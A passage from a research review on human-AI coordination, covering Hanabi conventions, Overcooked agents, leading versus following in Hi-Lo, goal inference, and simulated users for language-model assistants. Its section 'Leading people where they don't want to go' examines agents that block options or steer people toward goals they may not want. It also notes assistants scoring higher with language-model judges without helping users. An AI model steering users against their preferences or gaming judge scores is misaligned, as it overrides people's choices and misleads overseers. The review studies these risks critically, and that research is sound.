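| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone alone | 2.1 | 3.3 |

(DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi. It played only 100 games, so its scores are rough and say little about current models.)

Fictitious co-play had done well with people in the cooking game, but in Hanabi an agent trained this way, with 144 saved partners from 36 self-play runs, scored only 14 points with the two-player proxies. Each of the saved partners may have had its own code, and learning many private codes doesn't teach an agent the one people use. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent, so a better version may be possible.

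Off-belief learning ranked first among two-player methods, though it used no human games. More human data would probably have changed the ranking, since a best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored 22.6, close to the 22.8 that the proxies scored with each other. However, that agent had an advantage because the proxies were built from the same collection.

The best response to a clone also predicted human moves very badly, with a cross-entropy loss of 10.8, compared with 0.86 for the clone alone. Yet the clone scored only 2.1 points. An agent can therefore work well with human-like partners without playing like them, provided that they understand each other's hints.

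### Which meanings the rules can't supply

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better players do than the literal content of hints would predict. For each card played, they calculate the probability that it won't fit, using only what the hints literally reveal and the cards the player could see at the time. They then compare the average probability with the actual failure rate.

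In 425 games between people on hanab.live, literal content predicted that 31.4% of the cards would fail, but only 5.3% did. The difference was 26.2 percentage points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. (A partner who simply tends to point at playable cards also creates such a difference, so it doesn't prove that the pair had an agreed code.)

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three rule-based agents. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose hints by considering how the person would interpret them, while the third, Outer, did not. When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed about 8% of the time with each of the first two agents and 31% of the time with Outer. People evidently read intentions into Outer's hints too, although it had chosen them without considering how they would be interpreted.

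They did even worse with cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22% of these cards failed, compared with a literal prediction of 69%. With AI partners, 84% failed, compared with a prediction of 72%. The human players presumably drew conclusions from what the agent did or didn't hint, as they might with another person, and got them wrong. Assuming that a partner shares one's conventions can therefore mislead the person as well as the agent.

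A follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, finds that people and off-belief agents largely agree on the common uses of hints. For the conventions they share, human play is about as close to level 2 as to level 5. The clearest exception is a hint that points to one card but leads the partner to play another. A pair might agree, for example, that pointing to a card that isn't playable yet means "play your newest card first".

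When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted from the literal content of the hints. For the level-5 agents, the difference was only 14 points. The same pattern appeared in the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Plays of this kind are rare, making up about 4% of human plays in the first collection. The players also belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may use fewer of them.

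The level-5 agents averaged 24.2 points with their own copies, against 18.5 for the human pairs, so lack of skill can't explain their failures. More games with other agents wouldn't help if those agents don't use the convention either. In the cooking game, a competent agent can often see what needs doing from the state of the kitchen. But when a hint's meaning depends on a habit that people have taught one another, the agent has to learn that habit from recordings of their play, from a description, or from its partner during the game.

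## When people adapt to the agent

People can also learn the agent's habits, but most of the training methods described so far leave this out. A clone or a frozen partner never learns to follow a better plan, however often the agent offers it, so training with one gives the agent no incentive to keep offering it.

### Holding to Hi

In an example with invented numbers, an agent and a person play 20 rounds of Hi-Lo. Each round scores 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and 0 otherwise. The person starts by playing Lo. After each round in which the agent plays Hi, she switches permanently to Hi with probability $s$.

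A human model fitted to her first few rounds would predict Lo every time. The best response to that model is Lo, which earns 20 points over the 20 rounds. The model would seem right, because she never switches while the agent plays Lo.

Suppose the agent plays Hi in every round instead. In round $t$ she is still at Lo with probability $(1-s)^{t-1}$, so for any $s$ above zero the agent earns on average

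$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}2\bigl[1-(1-s)^{t-1}\bigr]=2\left(20-\frac{1-(1-s)^{20}}{s}\right).$$

| $s$ | Matching her at Lo | Holding to Hi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 19.7 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 36.0 |

The break-even point is about 0.08, so sticking with Hi earns more even if she is quite slow to change. At $s=0.25$, a self-play agent that always plays Hi earns 12 points more than an agent with an accurate model of what she is doing now. But the self-play agent does better only by luck, because it would also play Hi to the end with someone who never switched, and earn nothing.

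The mistake is to model her as a fixed policy when she can learn, rather than to choose a best response. If $h$ describes how her play changes in response to the agent, then holding to Hi is a better response to $h$ than matching her whenever $s$ is above the break-even point.

### Evidence that people adapt

Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that people adapt to a self-play agent once they work out what it is doing. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a case of this in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023). Their method, COLE, trains an agent mostly with the members of a growing pool that are hardest to cooperate with. They recruited 148 students and kept the data of 130, after excluding questionnaires that were incomplete or gave the lowest mark to everything. The second exclusion may have removed some of the least satisfied people. Every student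 played in each of the five kitchens for one minute with the COLE agent and one minute with one of four comparison agents.

The COLE agent got the best ratings in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population did slightly better, both in ratings and in score. Li and colleagues looked at the recorded games and trace this to the rival's steady habit of going anticlockwise, which people quickly learned to fit in with. The COLE agent changed its route to suit the situation, so people found it harder to predict and got in its way more often. (Li and colleagues say that people fitted in by choosing the opposite direction. They don't explain how this avoided collisions in such a narrow ring.)

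When two people meet in a corridor and both step aside, they may block each other again. If one of them keeps straight on, the other can get past. An agent that always adapts may cause the same problem with a person who is also adapting. If the agent has a fixed habit instead, the person can adapt to it.

Being easy to adapt to is a real advantage with a partner who can learn. Li and colleagues nonetheless treat the rival's good ratings as a misconception, since the agent was merely easy to adapt to and did worse with the human proxy, which can't learn. Their explanation that people adapted to the agent rests on watching games in one kitchen, and they report no counts. In the final comparison, people preferred the COLE agent to all four rivals, with the widest margin over the self-play agent, so a firm habit isn't enough to please them.

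Robotics researchers have built the switching probability into the agent. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. She heads for the left bottle, but the right one is the better choice. In their model, she switches with probability $\alpha$ to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing, and otherwise keeps her own. $\alpha$ plays the same role as $s$ in the Hi-Lo example.

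The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it starts by moving straight ahead, between the bottles, and watches the joystick. If she stops pushing left, the robot concludes that she is adaptable and leads her to the right bottle. If she keeps pushing left, it gives way. In an experiment with 51 people, this robot did better at the task than one that always followed the user, and people trusted it about as much. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), which summarizes this and related work, reports that many users adapted. A robot that ignored the joystick necessarily did best at the task, but people trusted it less.

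### Learning to influence a partner

In the bottle task, the designers wrote the model of how people change. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead had an agent learn how to influence people from recorded games. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator or further play. Their version also lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain, since those estimates are the least reliable.

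The agent can combine parts of different games. In one recording, a player changes her mind and puts a plate down on a counter. In another, a player picks up a plate because it is nearby. The first game ends in a state like the one where the second begins, so the agent credits putting down the plate with the value of the delivered soup. It learns to leave a plate beside its partner so that she will serve the soup, although no one in the recordings had done this on purpose.

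Hong and colleagues changed the rewards to give the agent a reason to influence people. In a version of Asymmetric Advantages, a soup was worth double if the person delivered it, and in a version of Forced Coordination, a soup made only of tomatoes was worth double. Ten people played with each agent, for 30 rounds per kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher than two clones of human play and a fictitious co-play agent. Its teams also earned much more in the last 100 timesteps of a round than in the first 100. This is weak evidence of learning, because each round starts with empty pots, so the score would rise even without learning.

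In a second experiment, tomato soups were again worth double, but this time the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent moves. It learned to stand in her way when she went for onions and to go back to its own work once she turned to the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it scored well above the other agents. To check the reason better than the first experiment had, Hong and colleagues then paired all the agents with a program that always fetched onions, and their scores were about the same. The agent's advantage therefore depended on having a partner who could change, not simply on being a better cook.

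The evidence for another recent method is less direct. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, train agents to steer a team towards ways of working that have scored well before:

1. They train a pool of five teams. The agents earn a bonus for acting differently from the other teams, and another for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely.
2. They train a program to look at the last 20 timesteps of a game and estimate the probability $p_t(m)$ that team $m$ is playing.
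3. They give each team a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1 and calculate the quality of the current play, $Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)S(m)$.
4. They train a new agent with frozen partners from the pool. Besides the ordinary reward, it earns half of any rise in $Q$ over the next ten timesteps.

For example, suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.4, and the current play resembles the better team with probability 0.3. Then $Q$ is 0.58. If that probability rises to 0.6, $Q$ becomes 0.76 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.09. The agent loses nothing when $Q$ falls, so in principle it could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the play get worse and then improving it again. However, the bonus is small compared with the reward for soup.

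Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten each played alone with it, and the other 20 played in pairs with the agent as a third cook. Nobody was allowed to talk. Everyone also played with two other agents, one trained with a maximum-entropy population and one trained by GAMMA, the generative method of Liang and colleagues.

With one person, the steering agent scored significantly higher than the other two agents in a kitchen called Pipeline, where the cooks have to pass onions along a chain to get them to a pot. It averaged 251, against 217 and 174 ($p=.039$ and $p=.004$). With two people, it scored significantly higher in Forced Coordination, with 479 against 435 and 423 ($p=.035$ for both). It had no significant lead in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size.

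We can't tell from these scores whether the agent steered anyone. Its bonuses in training may just have made it a better cook, and Sheng and Paleja didn't compare people's behaviour with and without the steering. The agent's training partners were also frozen, so it couldn't practise persisting until a partner learns, which is what matters in the repeated Hi-Lo game.

### What people want from a partner

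Strouse and colleagues found that people could prefer one agent to another even when the two scored about the same. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested whether control over the agent is one reason for such preferences. They trained an agent with extra private rewards for delivering soup, putting onions in pots and putting soup in dishes. The weights of these rewards changed at random from round to round in training, and the agent could see them. A person can later set the weights to make the agent do more or less of each job.

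With the weights set to neutral and hidden from players, this agent scored higher than a self-play agent in four of the five kitchens, in a test with 59 people. McDonald and Gonzalez then recruited 116 people and gave each of them three kinds of partner:

- a controllable one, for which the person chose "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage" for deliveries and for onions before each round;
- a fixed one, whose settings she could see but not change;
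- a hidden one, whose settings she could neither see nor change.

After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-point scale. Using a regression to compare rounds with the same score, McDonald and Gonzalez found that people rated the controllable partner, whose settings they chose, on average 1.4 points more enjoyable and 1.6 points more effective than the hidden one ($p<.001$ for both). The fixed partner, whose settings they could see but not choose, seemed more predictable than the hidden one, but not significantly more enjoyable or effective.

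The effect on enjoyment was about as large as that of delivering one more soup. After trying all three partners, people chose one for a final round, and the controllable one was the most popular choice in every kitchen. Control changed people's preferences even when the score stayed the same, though the score was held constant statistically and not by the design of the experiment. People may also have used the settings to get a division of labour that suited them in ways the score doesn't capture.

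In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a willingness to give up some points for a predictable partner. But after a few rounds, people may not have known which settings scored best. People also rated a partner lower for ignoring its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves. An agent that accepts a person's instructions and then steers her toward something else may therefore annoy her more than one that never offered a choice.

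### Leading people where they don't want to go

An agent that leads may follow a plan the person doesn't want. Someone who keeps playing Lo may not have noticed that Hi is better, or she may have a reason to prefer Lo, and the agent sees the same moves in both cases. The person who chose tomato soup in Yu and colleagues' study did so deliberately. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that is wrong about people's values will push them towards the wrong goal. Sheng and Paleja warn that a steering agent could pursue the task reward at the expense of what its users prefer.

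A rise in the score doesn't show why a person switched. When an agent blocks the way to the onions, a person may turn to the tomatoes because she has understood that they are worth more, or because she is tired of waiting. Both switches count the same in $s$.

One reply is that following isn't neutral either. An agent that always matches a person at Lo helps to keep her there, even if she would prefer Hi. Hong and colleagues point out that an agent with better information can act as a kind of coach. This reply works when the person shares the goal and only lacks information, but the agent may not know whether that is the case.

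A second reply is that the robot in the bottle task gives way to anyone who insists. Only the robot's movements affect the task, so a robot rewarded only for completing it would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract points whenever the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. If the user is stubborn, these penalties add up until the robot scores better by following her. But the designer decides how large the penalty is, and the method protects stubborn people better than obliging ones. Someone who has a good reason to want the bottle on the left, but who tends to give in, will end up with the one on the right.

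How the agent leads also matters. It can put a plate on the counter, which the person can ignore without losing anything, or it can stand in front of the onions, which takes away an option. An agent limited to offers like the plate would influence fewer people, but those who changed would be more likely to have done so because they understood why the change helped. The study of controllable agents suggests another safeguard, letting the person choose the division of labour and having the agent lead only within it. She can then overrule the agent without having to wait for it to give way.

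### When leading beats following

The repeated Hi-Lo example can be made more general. Suppose the partnership lasts $N$ rounds, a round at Hi is worth $v$, a round at Lo is worth 1, and each mismatch costs $c$. If the agent holds to Hi, the average number of mismatched rounds is

$$M=\frac{1-(1-s)^N}{s},$$

and leading earns more than matching when

$$v(N-M)-cM>N.$$

These are the break-even values of $s$ for $v=2$:

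| Rounds together | Mismatch earns nothing ($c=0$) | Mismatch costs a point ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.028 |

Over 100 rounds, leading is worthwhile even with a person who has only a 2% chance of switching after each attempt, as long as there is no penalty for a mismatch. Over five rounds, it is worthwhile only if the person learns quickly. In many of the experiments, people had only about a minute at a time with each agent. Such tests measure how well an agent works with people who have barely had time to learn its habits, which favours agents that follow.

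A mismatch does more harm in some tasks than in others. In Counter Circuit, an agent that leaves an onion on the counter to suggest passing loses a few steps if nobody takes it. A self-driving car that pulls out to teach another driver to give way risks a crash, which would not be justified even if the driver learned quickly.

If $v$ is 1 or less, the agent never gains by leading. This applies when the person doesn't want what the agent is steering towards, since Hi may be worth less to her than Lo whatever the scoreboard shows. It also applies to ties, such as the two directions round the ring, where the agent should go the person's way unless she is trying to go the agent's way at the same time.

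An agent rarely knows $s$ in advance, but it can try Hi for a limited time. Suppose half of all people never switch and the other half have $s=0.25$, again over 20 rounds with $v=2$ and $c=0$. Always matching earns 20, and always holding to Hi earns 16 on average. An agent that tries Hi for up to four rounds, and goes back to Lo if the person hasn't followed, earns 16 with people who never switch and about 29 with the others, or 22.6 on average. (If the person switches just after the fourth attempt, the agent sees this a round later and returns to Hi.) But if nine in ten people never switched, even a single attempt would lose more than it gained.

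## The same assumption in goal inference and language-model assistants

An agent that watches a person play Lo can't tell from her moves whether she prefers Lo or has overlooked Hi. To help her, it has to work out what she wants, and the usual method is to run a human model in reverse. The model gives the probability of each action for a person with a given goal, and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal:

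$$p(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\ \propto\ p(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,p(\text{goal}).$$

If the first factor on the right assumes that people always act optimally, the agent will read every mistake as a preference.

### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose a person in the Counter Circuit kitchen carries her onions all the way round because she hasn't noticed that she could pass them across the counter. The agent thinks she either wants soup as fast as possible, with probability 0.9, or wants to cook without help, with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

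An agent that assumes she is optimal concludes from a single trip that she wants to cook without help, because someone who wanted speed would never walk round. It then leaves her alone.

Noisy rationality, which allows for random mistakes, only delays this conclusion. Suppose the agent expects a person to take the wrong route 10% of the time. After she takes it once, the probability that she wants to cook alone is 0.5. After she takes it five times, the odds that she wants to cook alone are 6,561 to 1, because the model treats one repeated mistake as five independent ones.

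The agent also has to consider that she may want speed but not know the shortcut. She would make the same trips if she wanted to cook alone, so the agent can't tell the two explanations apart by watching longer. It would have to ask her, or hand an onion across and see what she does.

### People who teach and people who just act

A person who knows that a machine is trying to learn her goal may choose actions that make the goal clear. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether the machine should assume she will do this. They model goal inference as a common-payoff game in which only the person knows the reward. In the best joint plans, she generally teaches as well as acts, and the machine interprets her actions as teaching.

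Milli and Dragan call a person who teaches in this way pedagogic, and one who simply pursues the goal literal. They label a robot pedagogic or literal according to which kind of person it assumes it is working with. The pedagogic robot therefore relies on her to do her part of a better joint plan. The literal robot still expects her to be fairly competent, but not to be thinking about what it will learn from her.

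In their example, the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to infer from a person's route whether the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives a probability of zero, because such a person would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

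To see what each error costs, suppose the robot then makes a trip of its own. Crossing the grass earns 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, and the pavement earns nothing. With these invented payoffs, the average scores are:

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a teacher. It does worst with anyone else, because it avoids grass that it could have used. The literal robot crosses the grass every time, since a probability of 1/3 is enough to justify the risk.

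Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every common-payoff game. Write $r_0$ and $h_0$ for the literal robot and person, and $r_1$ and $h_1$ for the pedagogic ones. Then

$$J(r_1,h_1)\ \ge\ J(r_0,h_1)\ \ge\ J(r_0,h_0)\ \ge\ J(r_1,h_0).$$

The first step holds because $r_1$ is the best response to $h_1$, and the last because $r_0$ is the best response to $h_0$. The middle step requires only that a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. So the team never scores lower when the robot wrongly assumes a literal person than when it wrongly assumes a pedagogic one.

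The theorem, however, compares scores, not regret, which is how much a robot loses compared with the best robot for a given person. In the grass example, the literal robot's regret is 0.5 points with a pedagogic person, while the pedagogic robot's is only 0.25 with a literal person. If more than a third of people teach, the pedagogic robot earns more on average. The literal assumption is safer in that its worst case is better, but choosing between the two also requires knowing how people behave.

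### What people did when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then play in a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

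Milli and Dragan then had simulated robots guess the rules from the recorded routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot also guessed slightly less accurately than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, which is when it was supposed to have an advantage. That difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that the literal robot is better with teachers.

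The advantage did appear with simulated teachers, so the real ones must have differed from the model. One difference is that people vary, and the pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in this simulation, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

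A mixed model predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose people with goal A choose action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B choose action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Only action 2 leaves doubt about the goal, and it comes from people with goal B two times out of three. A model can predict action 3 badly without harming the inference, since only people with goal B choose it. The inference depends on getting the odds of each goal right when someone chooses action 2, and a model with worse predictions overall may do that better.

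Yang and colleagues' plain clone had a similar fault: it predicted well on average but couldn't cook. In Hanabi, by contrast, agents that read some intention into hints did better with a human clone than agents that took the hints literally. People give hints to inform their partner, whereas a person crossing a park may only want to get to the other side.

### What language models expect of people

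An assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, also has to infer what its user wants. Nobody writes a human model into it, but researchers can test how it models people by having it predict their choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models this way on 9,831 choices between gambles from a large collection of human decisions.

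A typical problem might offer a sure $5 or a one-in-two chance of $12. The gamble has the higher expected value, $6, but many people would take the sure money. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the models' predictions matched people's actual choices, and how closely they matched the simple rule of always taking the higher expected value. These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

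| | With the expected-value rule | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.48 | |

The models predicted that people would follow the rule much more often than they did. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions fitted the rule less well, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices but increased the average squared error for most models, probably because it made their predictions nearly all-or-nothing. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than when it was asked about people.

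A second test ran in the opposite direction. The models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking that people gave. People's own ranking was almost exactly what you would get by assuming that others choose rationally, so people make this assumption about one another too. An assistant that shares it may therefore seem to understand a user while misreading her in the same way an onlooker would. (The test can't show how often such readings are wrong, because there were no true preferences to check them against.)

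Liu and colleagues first posted these results in June 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five. Several later studies look at what models choose for themselves, which is a different question:

- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' decisions generally fit the principle of expected utility and don't replicate human decision-making.
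- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find a split. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models answer more like people. In tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often give the rational answer.
- Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard and a premium product. Describing a purchase as a treat made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium one, a shift in the same direction as in people. But in only 26% of cases did the models' sensitivity to price and quality change in the way that a theory of human choice predicts.

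A model may choose rationally and still know that people don't, or it may share a human bias without expecting it in others. These studies therefore neither confirm nor overturn the 2024 finding for current models.

### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Reinforcement learning in conversation requires thousands of user replies, so designers usually instruct a second language model to play the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants trained this way are any better with people.

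They started each time from the same small assistant, with about 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user:

1. A role-played user is a language model with instructions to act as a person who has a certain aim, such as shortening a text.
2. Another version of the role-played user also gets a personality, such as being impatient.
3. A fine-tuned user is the same language model after further training on what real people wrote to chatbots.

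The assistant receives the conversation but not the user's aim. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which receive both, score the conversation, and the assistant learns from that score.

Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with users it hadn't trained with, much as cross-play does with cooking agents. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from language-model judges:

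| Test user | Before training | Trained with role-played user | Trained with personalities | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All three trained assistants did about equally well with the role-played user, but the one trained with that user fell well behind the others with the fine-tuned users. A designer who tested it only with its training partner would have missed this difference.

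In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing. At each turn, they saw answers from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. They chose the assistant trained with the role-played user over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time.

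The judges' scores are part of the problem. Even with the fine-tuned user, the judges rated the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one, yet people saw no difference. Some of what the assistant learned may have raised its scores without making it better for users.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model with stronger ones, the resulting assistants did not improve significantly, though a larger fine-tuned simulated user did produce a better assistant. On a benchmark built from real requests, the fine-tuned user helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user.

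### Testing an assistant with a simulated user

Simulated users also serve as test partners, as human proxies do in Overcooked-AI. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how well simulated users fill this role on τ-bench, where an assistant handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

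It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all the details at once, while a person might start with only her first name and a vague request. About half of GPT-4o's messages (49%) were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

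The four models built specially to imitate users were an exception, since the assistant did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. In a small trial, a prompt based on the findings and meant to add realism made one simulated user more human in some respects but less so overall.

The gap of up to 14 points shows that a simulated test can overstate how well an assistant does with people, but not that the assistant relies on an ideal customer. A customer who leaves out her order number makes the task harder for any assistant, so part of the gap is due to the customers. Nobody has measured how well the best possible assistant would do with them. The participants were also playing assigned roles, and τ-bench's automatic check of success is doubtful, since people judged that 70.6%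 of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

A simulated user can still help rank assistants even if it overstates all their scores. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated and human ratings of assistants in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Giving each simulated user a profile of a person's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77.

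### How far the likeness to self-play goes

Training an assistant with a role-played user resembles self-play because the two are the same kind of system. In Suh and colleagues' study, they even came from the same family of models. The role-played user is clear, patient and cooperative, and the assistant's score rises more with that user than with people.

But the simulated user has a different role from the assistant, knows something the assistant doesn't, and stays frozen while the assistant learns. This setup is closer to training with a single human model, as Carroll and colleagues did, than to self-play. The two can't develop a private code together as self-play agents do in Hanabi, although the assistant can still learn to exploit the user's quirks. Both start with ordinary human language, so they share many conventions with people before training begins.

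The failure is also milder. Cooking agents trained by self-play often got stuck with people, whereas the assistant trained by role-play was merely no better than before. In the cooking game, a varied pool of simulated partners worked better than a single crude model that imitated human play. For the assistant, adding personalities helped, but a model trained on human conversations helped more. This may be because Suh and colleagues had far more human data than the cooking researchers did.

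Measurements support three claims about assistants. Simulated users behave differently from people, an assistant can score higher with them than with people, and training with a role-played user gave one small assistant no advantage with people in writing tasks. The claim that the large assistants now in use have learned to rely on an ideal user, or that they fail with real users for this reason, rests only on an analogy with the cooking game. Suh and colleagues blame conversations unlike those in training, and they found that the role-play-trained assistant fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on. Unfamiliar situations could explain this as easily as wrong expectations, and no experiment on assistants described here separates the two.

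### Language models in the kitchen

In Overcooked-AI, researchers can test more directly whether a language model's expectations about its partner matter. The program ProAgent describes the kitchen to a language model in words, has it infer what the partner intends, and then plans the next step. CausalPlan adds a score for the likely effects of each candidate action. Both are slow because they query the language model repeatedly during the game.

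Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the language model only beforehand. GPT-4o writes a program with two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts the partner's next task, and the other chooses the agent's own task in the light of that prediction. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner seems about to deliver it, the agent fetches onions for the next one. The method repeats these steps ten times:

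1. The language model writes or revises the rules.
2. The program plays with a simulated partner, and keeps the new rules if they score at least as well as the old ones.
3. The language model reads a record of the game, picks out a rule that caused trouble and suggests a change.

To find out whether prediction helps, Zhang and colleagues also made two reduced versions. In one, the language model wrote the prediction rules but the agent didn't use them when choosing its task. The other had no prediction rules. These are the average scores with other AI agents, taken over both starting positions:

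| Kitchen | Uses predictions in play | Predictions only while writing the rules | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 176 | 167 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 169 | 155 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 112 | 106 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 262 | 251 |
| Forced Coordination | 49 | 55 | 47 |

Leaving out prediction lowered the score slightly in every kitchen. In just two kitchens, using the predictions during play was better than using them only to write the rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI partners are sometimes hard to predict and that a wrong prediction can mislead the agent.

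The order was clearer with people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, most of them new to the game, and the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. Most of its leads were statistically significant. The version that used predictions only when writing the rules came second, and the version without predictions came last. So a program that acts on a prediction of its partner's next task can work better with people than a nearly identical program that doesn't.

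The study was small, with twenty people divided among five kitchens. They played only with the three versions of this method, so the study doesn't show how well the full version plays with people compared with a self-play agent or a varied-partner agent. ProAgent was too slow to include.

The prediction rules also assume that the partner acts sensibly. If she is holding an onion, they generally predict that she will put it in a pot. But they base their predictions on what she is holding and what she has just done, whereas the 2019 coupled planner assumed she would do whatever was best for the team. If she is carrying a dish when the best plan is for her to fetch an onion, the rules predict that she will use the dish.

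## What a team-reasoning agent needs when its partner is a person

In team reasoning, each player finds the best joint plan and does her own part in it. The self-play agents and the 2019 coupled planner both did their part of a joint plan, but they did badly with partners who weren't following the same plan. These failures could be evidence against team reasoning itself, or only against using it with a partner who isn't using it too.

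### Where the argument fails

The basic argument for team reasoning has four premises. Each of them holds or has a close counterpart when the agent's partner is a copy of itself, but most of them can fail when the partner is a person.

| Premise | Partner is a copy | Partner is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Both players belong to the team | True | True under the rules of the game |
| Both reason as team members, and both know this | Both run the same policy | Often false, or true without the other knowing |
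| Both want the highest team reward | True by design | Usually true, but some people want tomato soup or want to test the agent |
| One plan is best, and both know which | Training settles on one plan | She may not have noticed it, or several plans may tie |

Gold and Sugden show that the argument needs no separate premise that the partner will find and perform her part, because this follows from the other premises. If those premises hold and both players are rational, each can work out that the other will do her part. Gold and Sugden call this assurance, and the cooking agents lacked it with people. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, for example, an agent that leaves onions on the counter has no assurance that its partner will take them.

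The experiments don't refute the argument, because it gives a player reason to do her part only when its premises hold. But if those premises rarely hold with people, team reasoning is of little use for designing an agent to work with them, unless some version of it works with weaker premises.

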